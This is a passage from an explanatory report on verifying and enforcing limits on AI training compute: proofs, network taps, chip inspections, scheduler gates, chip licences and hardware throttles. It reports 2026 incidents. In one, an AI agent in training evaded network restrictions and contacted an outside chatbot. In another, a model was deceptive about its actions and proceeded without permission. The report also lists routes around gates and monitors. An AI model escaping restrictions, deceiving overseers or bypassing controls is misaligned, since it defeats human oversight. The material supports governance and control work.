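The design is also easier to apply to inference than to the training run in the permit rule. In inference, one tap can cover a few hundred chips, and much of the important traffic is text. Training chips exchange far more data, and they do so with the whole cluster. The verifier would have to treat all 10,000 chips as one unit, or tap links so fast that it could only sample their traffic. *AViD Workshop 2026* likewise focuses on inference for testing, particularly on proving which version of a model is running. Developers have their own reasons to want that proof, such as detecting insider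 tampering.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the permit rule, the statement could be that the developer knows weights, data and code that match the hashes it published before training, and that the training took less than 10^25 FLOP. The developer's software translates the computation into a very large set of equations that hold only if each step is correct, and compresses them into a short proof that the verifier can check without seeing the weights, data or code. In principle this would make the audit room unnecessary, because none of the verifier's machines would handle the developer's data.

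Producing the proof takes far more computation than the original work. One of the faster systems, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Proving only a random sample of requests makes this practical for inference. Cankaya calculates that a company with 200,000 GPUs could set aside 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rule. But this result covers only the requests the company declares. For a model 100 times larger, the proofs would also need about ten times as many GPUs.

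Training is harder to prove. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a recent governance analysis by Baker and others put the overhead at about 500,000 times the original work. At that rate, the example cluster would need about 40,000 years to prove its 29-day run.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this figure reflects how earlier systems worked rather than a basic limit. Those systems first convert the model's arithmetic into whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed, and they prove all of it. The new design proves small samples of the GPU's actual calculation.

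1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, the starting weights and a description of the model. It also publishes any limits it promises to keep, such as a maximum number of FLOP.
2. During training, the GPUs hash some of the intermediate results of every step, while taps owned by the auditor hash the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor picks a step at random. The developer repeats it on its own GPUs from stored weights.
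4. A proving program checks the repeated results against the earlier hashes and recalculates a random sample of the numbers. With 4,605 samples, an error affecting 1% of the numbers has about one chance in 10^20 of escaping.
5. Each proof carries forward a running total of FLOP and fails if the total exceeds the promised maximum.

The last step closely resembles the permit rule. The auditor would learn little about the model beyond its number of layers and approximate size. The table gives the projected costs for a $100 million run of a model with 405 billion parameters.

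| Item | Share of the training budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of additions | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s, then applied to the larger one |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised software; a simpler version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proofs for about 10,600 challenges | About 0.3% | Estimate |

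Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the total at roughly 2% to 10% and expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months. They think specialised verification chips would take six to ten years.

These are forecasts from a design, and only the slowdown from the fixed order of additions is based on a full training measurement. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, for a complete language model in the arithmetic GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call such a proof their riskiest milestone, and they would have to redesign the protocol if it turned out to be impossible. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than the one in their cost estimate.

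The design also excludes reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Many frontier developers now rely on at least one of these. Although its title claims that such verification "is possible", the paper is therefore best read as a research plan with a plausible budget.

Mathematical proofs can't replace the taps either, because they show only that the developer's records agree with one another. A developer could invent consistent records for a run that never happened, so the auditor needs some independent evidence from the hardware.

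The evidence needed for a rule about total computation could be quite simple. Servers that train a model together exchange data at every training step, so a network tap can count the steps for comparison with the developer's report. If the developer instead trained on α times as much data as it declared, checking the data behind Q random steps would expose this with probability 1 − α^(−Q). A developer who hid data to report 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP as 9.6 × 10^24 would face a 99% chance of detection after 16 checks.

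Hardware faults occasionally make a chip produce a wrong number without warning, which complicates every method that depends on exact matches. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which would mean between 70 and 700 errors in the example run. An honest developer will therefore fail an occasional check, and there is no reliable test yet for telling a real fault from a change that a dishonest developer tries to pass off as one.

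### Hidden compute

Every method so far relies on the verifier knowing about a particular chip or cable. Hidden compute can be spare capacity on declared chips, undeclared chips in a declared building, or an undeclared building. Even perfect evidence about the reported run would not reveal any of these. Published breakdowns of how a company uses its computing have the same weakness, because the percentages can be accurate even if the total is wrong.

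Spare capacity is the easiest of these to look for. Cankaya suggests simulating how much memory and computing the declared jobs should use, and comparing this with the chips' actual output. In another method, the memory challenge, the verifier fills all the supposedly free memory with random data and then demands pieces of it at short notice. If the developer is using that memory for something else, it can't answer, or it has to fetch the data from another machine and answers late. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, or hours if the storage drives are included. Experiments are at an early stage.

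*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that existing prototypes for checking inference leave enough slack for developers to work around them. It suggests stricter measures, such as accounting for more than 95% of all computation. An unaccounted 5% of the example cluster would be 500 chips, which would need about 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

To find undeclared chips, the verifier needs to know how many exist. Shavit proposes an international directory that tracks each chip from the factory to its current owner. It makes sense to start counting at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen worldwide could make chips suitable for efficient AI training. After that, each company that handles the chips would be responsible for any that went missing, and owners would report every sale or breakdown.

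A directory of chips soon goes out of date unless somebody checks it, so inspectors would choose chips from it at random and ask to see them, in the data centre or at a neutral site if the owner doesn't want visitors. They would check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Seeing the chip also confirms that its owner hasn't secretly sold it. Remote attestation can't fully replace inspection, because an owner who has broken into the chip can make it send false reports. Most physical attacks, however, leave damage that an inspector can find.

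The number of inspections looks manageable for large runs. Shavit calculates that if a company with 100,000 H100s spread a run of about 10^25 FLOP over a year to make it less conspicuous, roughly 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching it. This assumes that the run continues to twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before the run passes the limit shows only legal training. To catch a run by the time it reaches the limit, inspectors would have to examine about twice as many chips.

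Shavit also estimates that monitoring a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors each checking 1,000 chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Both estimates depend on a complete directory and on chips that log their own work, and neither exists. By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to locate some of them. A hidden stock would eventually lose its value if chips needed a regularly renewed licence to keep running, but this would not affect chips already sold without such a lock. About 800 untracked H100s could perform more than 10^25 FLOP in a year, and inspectors could easily mistake a site that small for an ordinary industrial building.

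## Gates run in software by data centres and developers

Once a monitor has a reliable total, acting on it needs little new technology. Because many teams want the same chips, every large cluster already runs software that decides which jobs start, how many chips each one gets and when it must stop. The same controls can be used to enforce a rule about AI computation.

### A job's path through the cluster

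Kubernetes and Slurm do much of the work of starting and managing jobs on computing clusters. Kubernetes starts and supervises programs across large groups of servers, and OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes using it for the company's research workloads. Slurm is a job scheduler common on research clusters. MIT Supercloud's *Monitoring System and Job Status* names it as the scheduler on the MIT supercomputer whose jobs Tang and colleagues classified. On a cluster with tools like these, a training job passes seven points where an operator could put a gate.

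1. Request. The developer submits a file that names the program, the number of chips, the expected duration and the account that will pay.
2. Identity check. The cluster establishes who sent the request and whether that person may start such a job. OpenAI ties permissions to a person's role and gives each role only what its work requires.
3. Policy check. Kubernetes passes the request to its admission controllers, which can accept it, alter it or reject it before anything starts. A rule that no job may use more than 1,000 chips without a permit number would go here.
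4. Quota. The cluster compares the request with what the account may still use.
5. Scheduling. Slurm keeps the job in a queue until enough chips are free. A user guide from CMC-AAU, which covers a university cluster, gives the command for putting a waiting job on hold, so that it can't start until somebody releases it. If an administrator placed the hold, the user can't lift it.
6. Running. Slurm can suspend a running job, resume it, cancel it, or cancel it and put it back in the queue.
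7. Renewal. Many clusters limit how long one job may last, so a long training run is really a chain of jobs, each starting from the checkpoint that the previous one saved. Every restart goes through the earlier gates again.

Renewal matters because an admission controller examines only requests. If the example run started as a single 29-day job, its permit would be checked only on the first day. With a 24-hour limit on each job, a run whose permission had lapsed could continue for at most one more day, which is 3.4% of the threshold. Shorter limits would shorten this overrun but waste more time on restarts. Each 15-minute restart would waste 2,500 chip-hours on the example cluster, or about $5,000 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

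Quotas differ in what they count. A Kubernetes quota limits how many chips an account holds at one moment, so a developer with a quota of 10,000 chips could use them all for years. Slurm can also give an account a budget of chip-minutes and kill its jobs when the budget runs out, which is much closer to the permit rule.

But the operator has to configure that budget carefully. Slurm's counter is mainly for sharing a cluster fairly, and by default its recorded usage decays with a half-life of seven days. Under steady use, the counter levels off at about ten days' worth, so a 29-day budget would never run out unless the operator turned off the decay. A provider that has no measured utilisation figure and assumes 100% would also stop the example run at 40% of the real limit.

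When Kubernetes sends a request to an outside program for a policy check and gets no answer, a one-word setting determines whether the request goes through (failing open) or is rejected (failing closed).

### Six ways to act on a job

The costs in this table are for the example run and assume that the developer rents the chips and saves a checkpoint every hour.

| Action | What the operator does | Cost to the developer | How to reverse it |
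|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Rejects a new job or holds it in the queue | Delay, but no lost work | Release the job; it starts when chips are free |
| Cap | Lets the job continue but grants no more chips | The run can't speed up | Raise the limit |
| Slow | Lowers the chips' power limit or takes some of them away | At half speed, the remaining time doubles | Almost at once for power; a restart if the number of chips changed |
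| Pause at a checkpoint | Saves the state of the training, then stops | A day's progress for each day of waiting, and about $480,000 a day if the rent continues | Restart from the checkpoint |
| End | Kills the job without waiting for a save | Up to an hour's work, worth about $20,000, plus the wait for a new start | Submit a new job from the last checkpoint |
| Suspend the account | Stops everything the customer runs and may lock its files | All of its jobs, including any service its own customers use | Usually a negotiation, so days or weeks |

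Unlike a pause at a checkpoint, Slurm's suspend command freezes a job where it is. Altair, which makes cluster management software, notes that a suspended job keeps its memory and isn't charged for running time. Suspending a job doesn't itself lose any work, but other jobs can't use that memory, and the provider may have to absorb the cost of idle hardware. If a server crashes while the job is suspended, unsaved work is lost. Suspending therefore makes sense for the minutes or hours in which a person reviews an alarm, and a checkpoint is safer for anything longer.

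None of these actions removes the model. If a provider pauses a training run at 99% of the limit, the nearly finished weights remain, and the developer may already have copied them.

### Warnings, a hold and a stop

If a developer has no permit to exceed 10^25 FLOP, a provider could combine Egan and Heim's warnings at fixed fractions of that limit with progressively stronger actions.

| Share of the limit | Reached after | What software does | What people do |
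|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.6 days | Notifies the developer | Nothing yet |
| 80% | 23.4 days | Notifies the developer and the authority | The developer applies for a permit or says when the run will end |
| 95% | 27.8 days | Refuses more chips and holds the next renewal | A reviewer decides whether the run may pass the limit |
| 100% | 29.2 days | Saves a checkpoint and pauses the job | The developer may appeal |

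The run is still legal at 95% of the limit, so the software holds only the job's next segment and lets the current one continue. The reviewer has about 35 hours before the run reaches the limit. Halving the cluster's speed would give the reviewer about 70 hours but delay the developer's run.

Warnings at fixed fractions of the limit work badly on faster hardware. With 100,000 chips, only 14 hours separate 80% from the limit, so if the warning came at eight on Friday evening, the authority would have until ten on Saturday morning to respond. The review at 95% would have to finish in three and a half hours. Warnings would work better if they were set by the time remaining, for example one week and two days before the projected crossing. The larger cluster needs less than three days for the whole run, so the one-week warning would fall before the start and the developer would have to apply in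 advance.

### Gates that depend on the model's behaviour

The gates described so far need no information about the model itself. A gate can also use test results from the model, allowing a run to continue only while they support the claim that continuing is safe.

In *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this kind for ordinary software, where an AI tool looks for bugs before a company accepts a code change. The gate returns pass, pass with exceptions, fail or inconclusive. The result is inconclusive if required evidence is missing, too old or from a different configuration. A written policy then determines whether to block the change or accept it with a recorded exception. When the researchers switched the tool to a different language model, evidence about the old model no longer counted.

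Updating 1,000 such verdicts took at most 1.62 seconds, but that time covers only the arithmetic on stored results. Testing a frontier model takes far longer. Training also changes the model at every step, so a test result strictly applies only to the version tested, and the gate's designers would have to decide how long to rely on it.

OpenAI closed several gates in 2026 because of how its models behaved. The first was for a model that can work alone for very long periods, which some employees were already using. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026, the model acted in unwanted ways that earlier tests had not revealed. People at the company decided to pause access. The company then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions in a session, since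 each step can look acceptable by itself.

That monitor can pause a session automatically. The user gets an alert and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user knows best what the task was, but probably also wants it finished.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company rated every miss as low severity, but it gave no detection rate. Because OpenAI also ran the test, graded the misses and decided to restore access, its account is stronger evidence that such a gate can operate than that access was restored at the right time.

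### The training pauses

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI imposed a wider pause on the use of frontier models in its research clusters, covering any run that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. This was in effect a manual admission check. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that point, while smaller runs tested the safeguards.

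According to the August post, the monitoring system also pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is the default, but a person has to do it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the inference it covers.

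The weakness of that arrangement showed on 20 September, when an AI agent in training got past the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's request, and a reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI blamed confusion over whether the monitor should have stopped the run by itself.

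OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports.

OpenAI made a separate decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model had become more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision blocked only the release, and OpenAI still hoped to train the same base model further.

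Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became public in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It separately delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

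People made all of these decisions about whole models or training programmes. Automatic stops have so far applied to single sessions and single jobs.

### Control Room

In November OpenAI announced a gate that covers individual jobs across its research clusters. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works.

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job obtains an identification number from a central service called Control Room. If the job uses a model as an agent, it must also be linked to an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough.
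2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitor sends its number to Control Room, and the engines refuse its later requests.

The last step takes up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject every request. OpenAI put the check in the engines because research teams change their code constantly, while there are few kinds of engine to secure. CIOL points out that the rest of the job may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model.

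The 35 seconds begin only once a person or a system decides to stop the job, and the delay in September came before that decision. The decision is now automatic for at least one kind of breach: work stops if the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Control Room would probably not stop the run in the permit example. Refusing inference cuts off the steady supply of model answers that reinforcement learning depends on, but the example run learns from 17 trillion tokens of existing text and does not need an inference engine. A gate for training on existing text has to act through the scheduler or on the chips.

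### Safety cases as a condition for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested using it for decisions about both developing and deploying AI models.

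On 28 September 2026, eight days after the chatbot incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. Full safety cases remain an aspiration, and OpenAI concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

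The idea of stopping development when safeguards fall short predates Control Room. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in the company policies it compared. Control Room links such a condition to the software that runs the jobs. People still have to judge whether a safety case deserves approval, and at OpenAI those people are insiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use or from there to release. It says the company's Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

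In OpenAI's latest proposal, reported by InfoCom, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. Altman and Brockman would base the levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. A training program can calculate perplexity at every checkpoint, so an automatic gate could use it easily. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

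### Customers who leave and operators who change the settings

A software gate controls only the jobs that pass through it. A provider's gate doesn't cover computers that a developer owns, and a customer refused by one provider can turn to others, possibly in other countries, as Ansari points out. A stop near the end of a run is especially easy to evade because little work remains. If the example developer reached the limit and wanted 10% more training, it could take its checkpoint to another provider and finish in 29 days on only 1,000 chips.

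An operator can also change its own gate. On the example cluster, an administrator could delete the admission rule, raise the chip-hour budget or move the job to an exempt account, usually with a single command. If the developer owns the cluster, that administrator works for the developer. Control Room has the same weakness, because OpenAI writes the rules, runs the service and employs the people who can switch it off. OpenAI continuously searches for inference engines that bypass Control Room, but CIOL notes that it has published no independent assessment of whether it has closed all such routes, and no figures on how often the system has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

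An operator can make tampering harder by requiring two people to approve any change to the gate and by sending a record of each change to someone outside the company. Attestation could show a verifier that the approved gate software was running when the chip replied. These measures would expose a secret change but would not stop an owner willing to break the rule openly.

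## Gates built into the chip

Any administrator who can change a cluster's software can switch off a gate that runs in that software. Some researchers therefore want to build the gate into the accelerator, where the owner could remove it only by attacking the hardware. The chip would need a regularly renewed permission and would stop or slow down if the permission lapsed, whatever software the owner ran.

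A gate built into a chip also moves with the chip. If smugglers moved the example cluster's 10,000 H100s to an unknown warehouse and kept them off the internet, there would be no account to suspend and no way to send a stop command. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues that a chip's permission to run therefore has to expire by itself. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) considers a different threat, an AI agent with broad access to a server that might change the software meant to restrain it. The paper therefore argues for putting the control at a level below any the agent can reach.

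The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, outlined a general design for such a gate (CNAS, 2024). Every high-performance AI chip for data centres would contain a hardened security module that blocks the chip if its firmware is invalid or, where the law requires a licence, if the licence is out of date. Later designs differ mainly in where they put this module and what happens when a check fails.

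### Offline licensing

In offline licensing, the chip checks a compute licence without contacting the authority that issued it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their firmware.

1. The owner sends the chip's identification number to the authority, by email if the chip has no internet connection.
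2. If the authority approves, it signs a small file that contains the chip's number, a licence number and a budget of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work.
3. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature, confirms that the licence is for this chip, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. It records the licence number in memory that the owner can't easily rewrite, and adds the budget to a counter.
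5. The counter falls with every cycle. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about six and a half days at an assumed 1.8 billion cycles a second. The budget therefore also acts as an expiry time, although it runs down only while the chip is on.

Ansari describes a variant by the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence falls back to 1% of its normal performance. That would presumably be enough for the owner to save some work and install a new licence. At 1%, the example cluster would need eight years to reach the limit of 10^25 FLOP from zero. But if its licences lapsed when a run was at 95% of the limit, it could finish the rest in about five months.

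RAND compared this scheme to Intel On Demand, a programme that let buyers of Intel's server processors pay to activate features already in the chip. Intel is reportedly discontinuing the programme (Tom's Hardware, *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*). TechRadar notes that buyers generally expect a chip's full capabilities when they pay for it. Intel's programme is evidence that a manufacturer can lock part of a processor behind a licence, but also that customers may not accept this.

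### How long a licence should last

If 10,000 chips perform 10^25 FLOP between them, each performs 10^21 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so a one-day licence would allow that many.

A shorter licence stops a run sooner after the authority decides to withhold renewal, but it leaves less time to repair the renewal system if it breaks down. In the table, each chip is assumed to request a renewal when half its allowance is left, and the renewal restores its full allowance.

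| Length of licence | Budget per chip | Most the run can add after the authority stops renewing | Longest breakdown certain to do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.14% of the threshold | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP | 3.4% | 12 hours |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 24% | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 1.03 × 10^21 FLOP | 103% | 15 days |

If the authority's signing service fails for three days, the example cluster keeps running with one-week licences. With one-day licences, it sits idle for at least two days, at a cost of about $1 million in rent. But with 30-day licences, a developer could complete the whole run after the authority had decided to stop it.

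Petrie suggests letting chips store several licences to avoid unnecessary interruptions. But seven stored one-day licences let a run continue as long as a single one-week licence does, and an owner who expected trouble could quietly save up 30 of them. To prevent this, the authority could issue new licences only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

The chip's memory also limits the choice. The safest place to record used licences is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but not restore, and Petrie estimates that an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 and used one per licence, each licence would have to last 18 days to cover a working life of five years. An 18-day licence lets through 62% of the threshold after a stop. Restarts make this worse, because switching off the chip erases the rest of the current budget and the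 next licence uses another fuse. Where the secure memory is too small, Petrie would have the chip send the authority a new request each time it starts.

This kind of licence controls individual chips, not the training runs that the permit rule covers. A chip that answers users' requests also performs 10^21 FLOP in about a month, so the authority has to keep renewing its licence. A developer could also move a half-finished run to 10,000 other licensed chips, so that no chip counted more than 5 × 10^20 FLOP for that run. To know when to withhold a licence, the authority still needs the records, classifiers or inspections that a software gate depends on. If it wanted to stop all large-scale training, it could stop renewing licences for the clusters capable of it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing for this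 purpose in their plan for an international "Compute Pause Button", together with tamper-proof limits on each chip's FLOP. They acknowledge that not all of these mechanisms are ready to deploy, particularly those that require hardware changes.

An owner could also try to defeat a firmware gate by loading an older release that doesn't check for licences, so the chip has to store a minimum version number and reject anything below it. Any release at or above the minimum will still run if the manufacturer has signed it. If one of these releases has an exploitable mistake, owners can keep using it until they raise the minimum, which a cheating owner would avoid doing.

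### Thousands of small off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes replacing the single lock with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block performs a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending a data packet left or right depending on the first digit of its address. The block performs this operation only while it has an allowance.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero operations. The block generates a random number and sends it through the owner to the authority, which signs it to create a licence. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. Because the random number is new each time, an old licence can't be reused. The only key stored in a block is the authority's public key, so an attacker who examines the block under a microscope finds no secret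 to steal.

Checking signatures takes up most of the circuit. Petrie cites a compact design with about 9,000 logic gates, or slightly under 40,000 transistors. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the chip.

Petrie's design is meant to reverse the usual advantage of attackers, who need only one attack to work while defenders have to block them all. The attacker has to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits beside them, which means disabling more than 50 million blocks on the example cluster. A laboratory that could edit one block a minute with an ion beam, which would be remarkably fast, would need 95 years on a single machine. The wiring of a modern AI chip is also finer than most common ion-beam tools can resolve.

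Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip, because an attack that worked on every block at once would take much less effort than defeating them separately. One kind uses no cryptography and instead shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority. Each monthly renewal requires 50 of those bits, chosen at random. In the worst case, after five years an eavesdropper has seen half the secret and has to guess the other 25 of the 50 bits. That takes up to 2^25 attempts, or about a year if the block accepts one attempt a second.

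Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. Experience with bank cards suggests that a block also needs protection against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage, and this protection takes up space. Blocks five times as large would still occupy only 2.5% of the chip, but they would be harder to fit among the circuits they control.

Having more locks also creates more chances for one to fail. The example cluster would contain 100 million blocks, and if one in a million failed in service, about 1% of the chips would have at least one faulty block. Petrie expects the usual chip design and testing methods to control such faults, as they do for other chip components.

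Renewals could also let secrets leak from a disconnected data centre. Petrie says each chip must send about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 random numbers of 128 bits each take up 160 kilobytes, which adds up to 1.6 gigabytes per renewal across the cluster. If someone had sabotaged the chips to send pieces of a model instead of random numbers, daily renewals could leak the 100-billion-parameter model's 200 gigabytes of weights in about four months.

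### A processor that watches the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, put the gate in a second chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which an accelerator and its memory share a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor. This ordinary programmable processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can read all the data and instructions going in and out, as well as some of what happens inside the accelerator. It can also encrypt and sign what it sends, so a regulator can trust a report that has passed through the owner's network. One guarantee processor could manage several accelerators in the same enclosure.

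The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early work on the idea, set two requirements. There must be no practical way to bypass the check and keep the device usable, even with sophisticated physical tampering. The authorities must also be able to change the rule without changing the hardware.

The second requirement separates FlexHEG from a simple licence. An off-switch checks only whether its allowance has run out, whereas a guarantee processor can run a program. According to Ansari, the design supports counting a model's FLOP across chips without double-counting, and checking training data by its hashes. Of the designs for gates in hardware, FlexHEG comes closest to enforcing the permit rule as written. Its guarantee processors could in principle attach a signed running total of FLOP to the model's weights, and halt the job at 10^25 FLOP if it had no permit. The total would carry over if the developer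 saved the model and resumed training under a new job name.

This design is also the hardest to engineer. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases its secrets and may blow fuses that permanently disable the chip, so a false alarm could destroy working hardware. All the accelerator's traffic has to pass through the guarantee processor, and Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down. In large training runs, chips exchange data at every step, so the delay could be considerable.

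In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed FlexHEG as a basis for international agreements on AI. Ansari quotes its designers as confident that some variant is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to have weaker security and less sophisticated rules. High physical security could take several years to achieve.

A cheaper option is to reuse the H100's existing counters and add a circuit that stops the chip when a counter reaches the maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined owner, because engineers built those counters for debugging. It might be enough for a regulator dealing with cooperative domestic companies, and Ansari would reserve sealed guarantee processors for verification between states.

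### Slowing the chip through its memory

Ma and Forzani of Princeton University wanted a gate with more settings than on and off. Their controls slow a chip by restricting its memory, because an accelerator can't use its arithmetic units while it waits for data. They simulated ten possible controls and chose four.

Three of the four controls act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares, and the fourth acts on shared memory, a smaller workspace inside each core. Their effect depends on what a language model is doing. The model first reads the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, then writes the answer one token at a time, which takes less arithmetic but constantly accesses memory. The table shows the speed lost when a control cuts a resource to one-eighth or makes a delay eight times as long.

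| Control | What it limits | Loss when reading | Loss when writing | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | How much data the cache holds | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 cycles |
| L2 delay | How soon the cache answers | 3% | 80% | No comparable figure |
| L2 bandwidth | How often the cache sends data | 66% | 19% | 5,000–7,000 cycles |
| Shared-memory ports | How many parts of the workspace a core can use at once | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 cycles |

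No single control slows both stages severely, so an operator who wanted to slow a whole inference service would have to combine them. Each switches in one cycle, but the chip needs longer to settle at its new speed. The slowest, cache size, takes 80,000 cycles because data already in the cache stays usable until new data replaces it. At the clock speed in the simulation, that is about 57 microseconds. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip in the unit.)

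The controls slow other work on the same chip much less. Ma and Forzani tried them on six programs from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion, and only one slowed down much, a physics simulation that also relies on shared memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores instead slowed nearly everything. The controls should also be cheap to build, since each needs at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements and similar mechanisms already exist in other processors.

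All the slowdowns come from a simulation of an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, running inference. Ma and Forzani assumed that some other system had already detected the dangerous behaviour and sent a genuine signal to the chip, and that no attacker could alter the chip's hardware. They did not test training. Training involves many of the same large matrix multiplications as reading a prompt, so reducing cache size might slow it too, but this would need to be measured.

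If an 80% slowdown carried over to training, it would suit the warning system described earlier. At one-fifth of the speed, the reviewer at the 95% stage would have a week instead of 35 hours, and the developer could return to full speed immediately if the reviewer approved. Slowing an agent that is already misbehaving seems less useful. Ma and Forzani argue that it allows time for an investigation, but an agent that needs only one short message to cause harm would still send it a few seconds later.

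### A slow decision and a fast counter

Circuits can react within microseconds, but people may need days to decide whether a workload should continue. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) therefore divides control between a slow loop and a fast loop. In the slow loop, which runs online, an authority decides once per period whether an AI agent may operate. If so, the authority signs a licence stating the model, a computing budget, start and end times, and a policy. In the fast loop, which runs on the chip, a FlexHEG processor subtracts each piece of work from the budget and halts the agent when the budget or the time runs out.

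The fast loop does not need to contact the authority. If the authority's servers go down, the chip keeps applying the last decision until the licence ends and then stops, so the system fails closed after a delay. A faster counter does not shorten that delay. If the authority decided once a week, the example run could continue for up to a week after the evidence changed, unless the authority could revoke the licence early.

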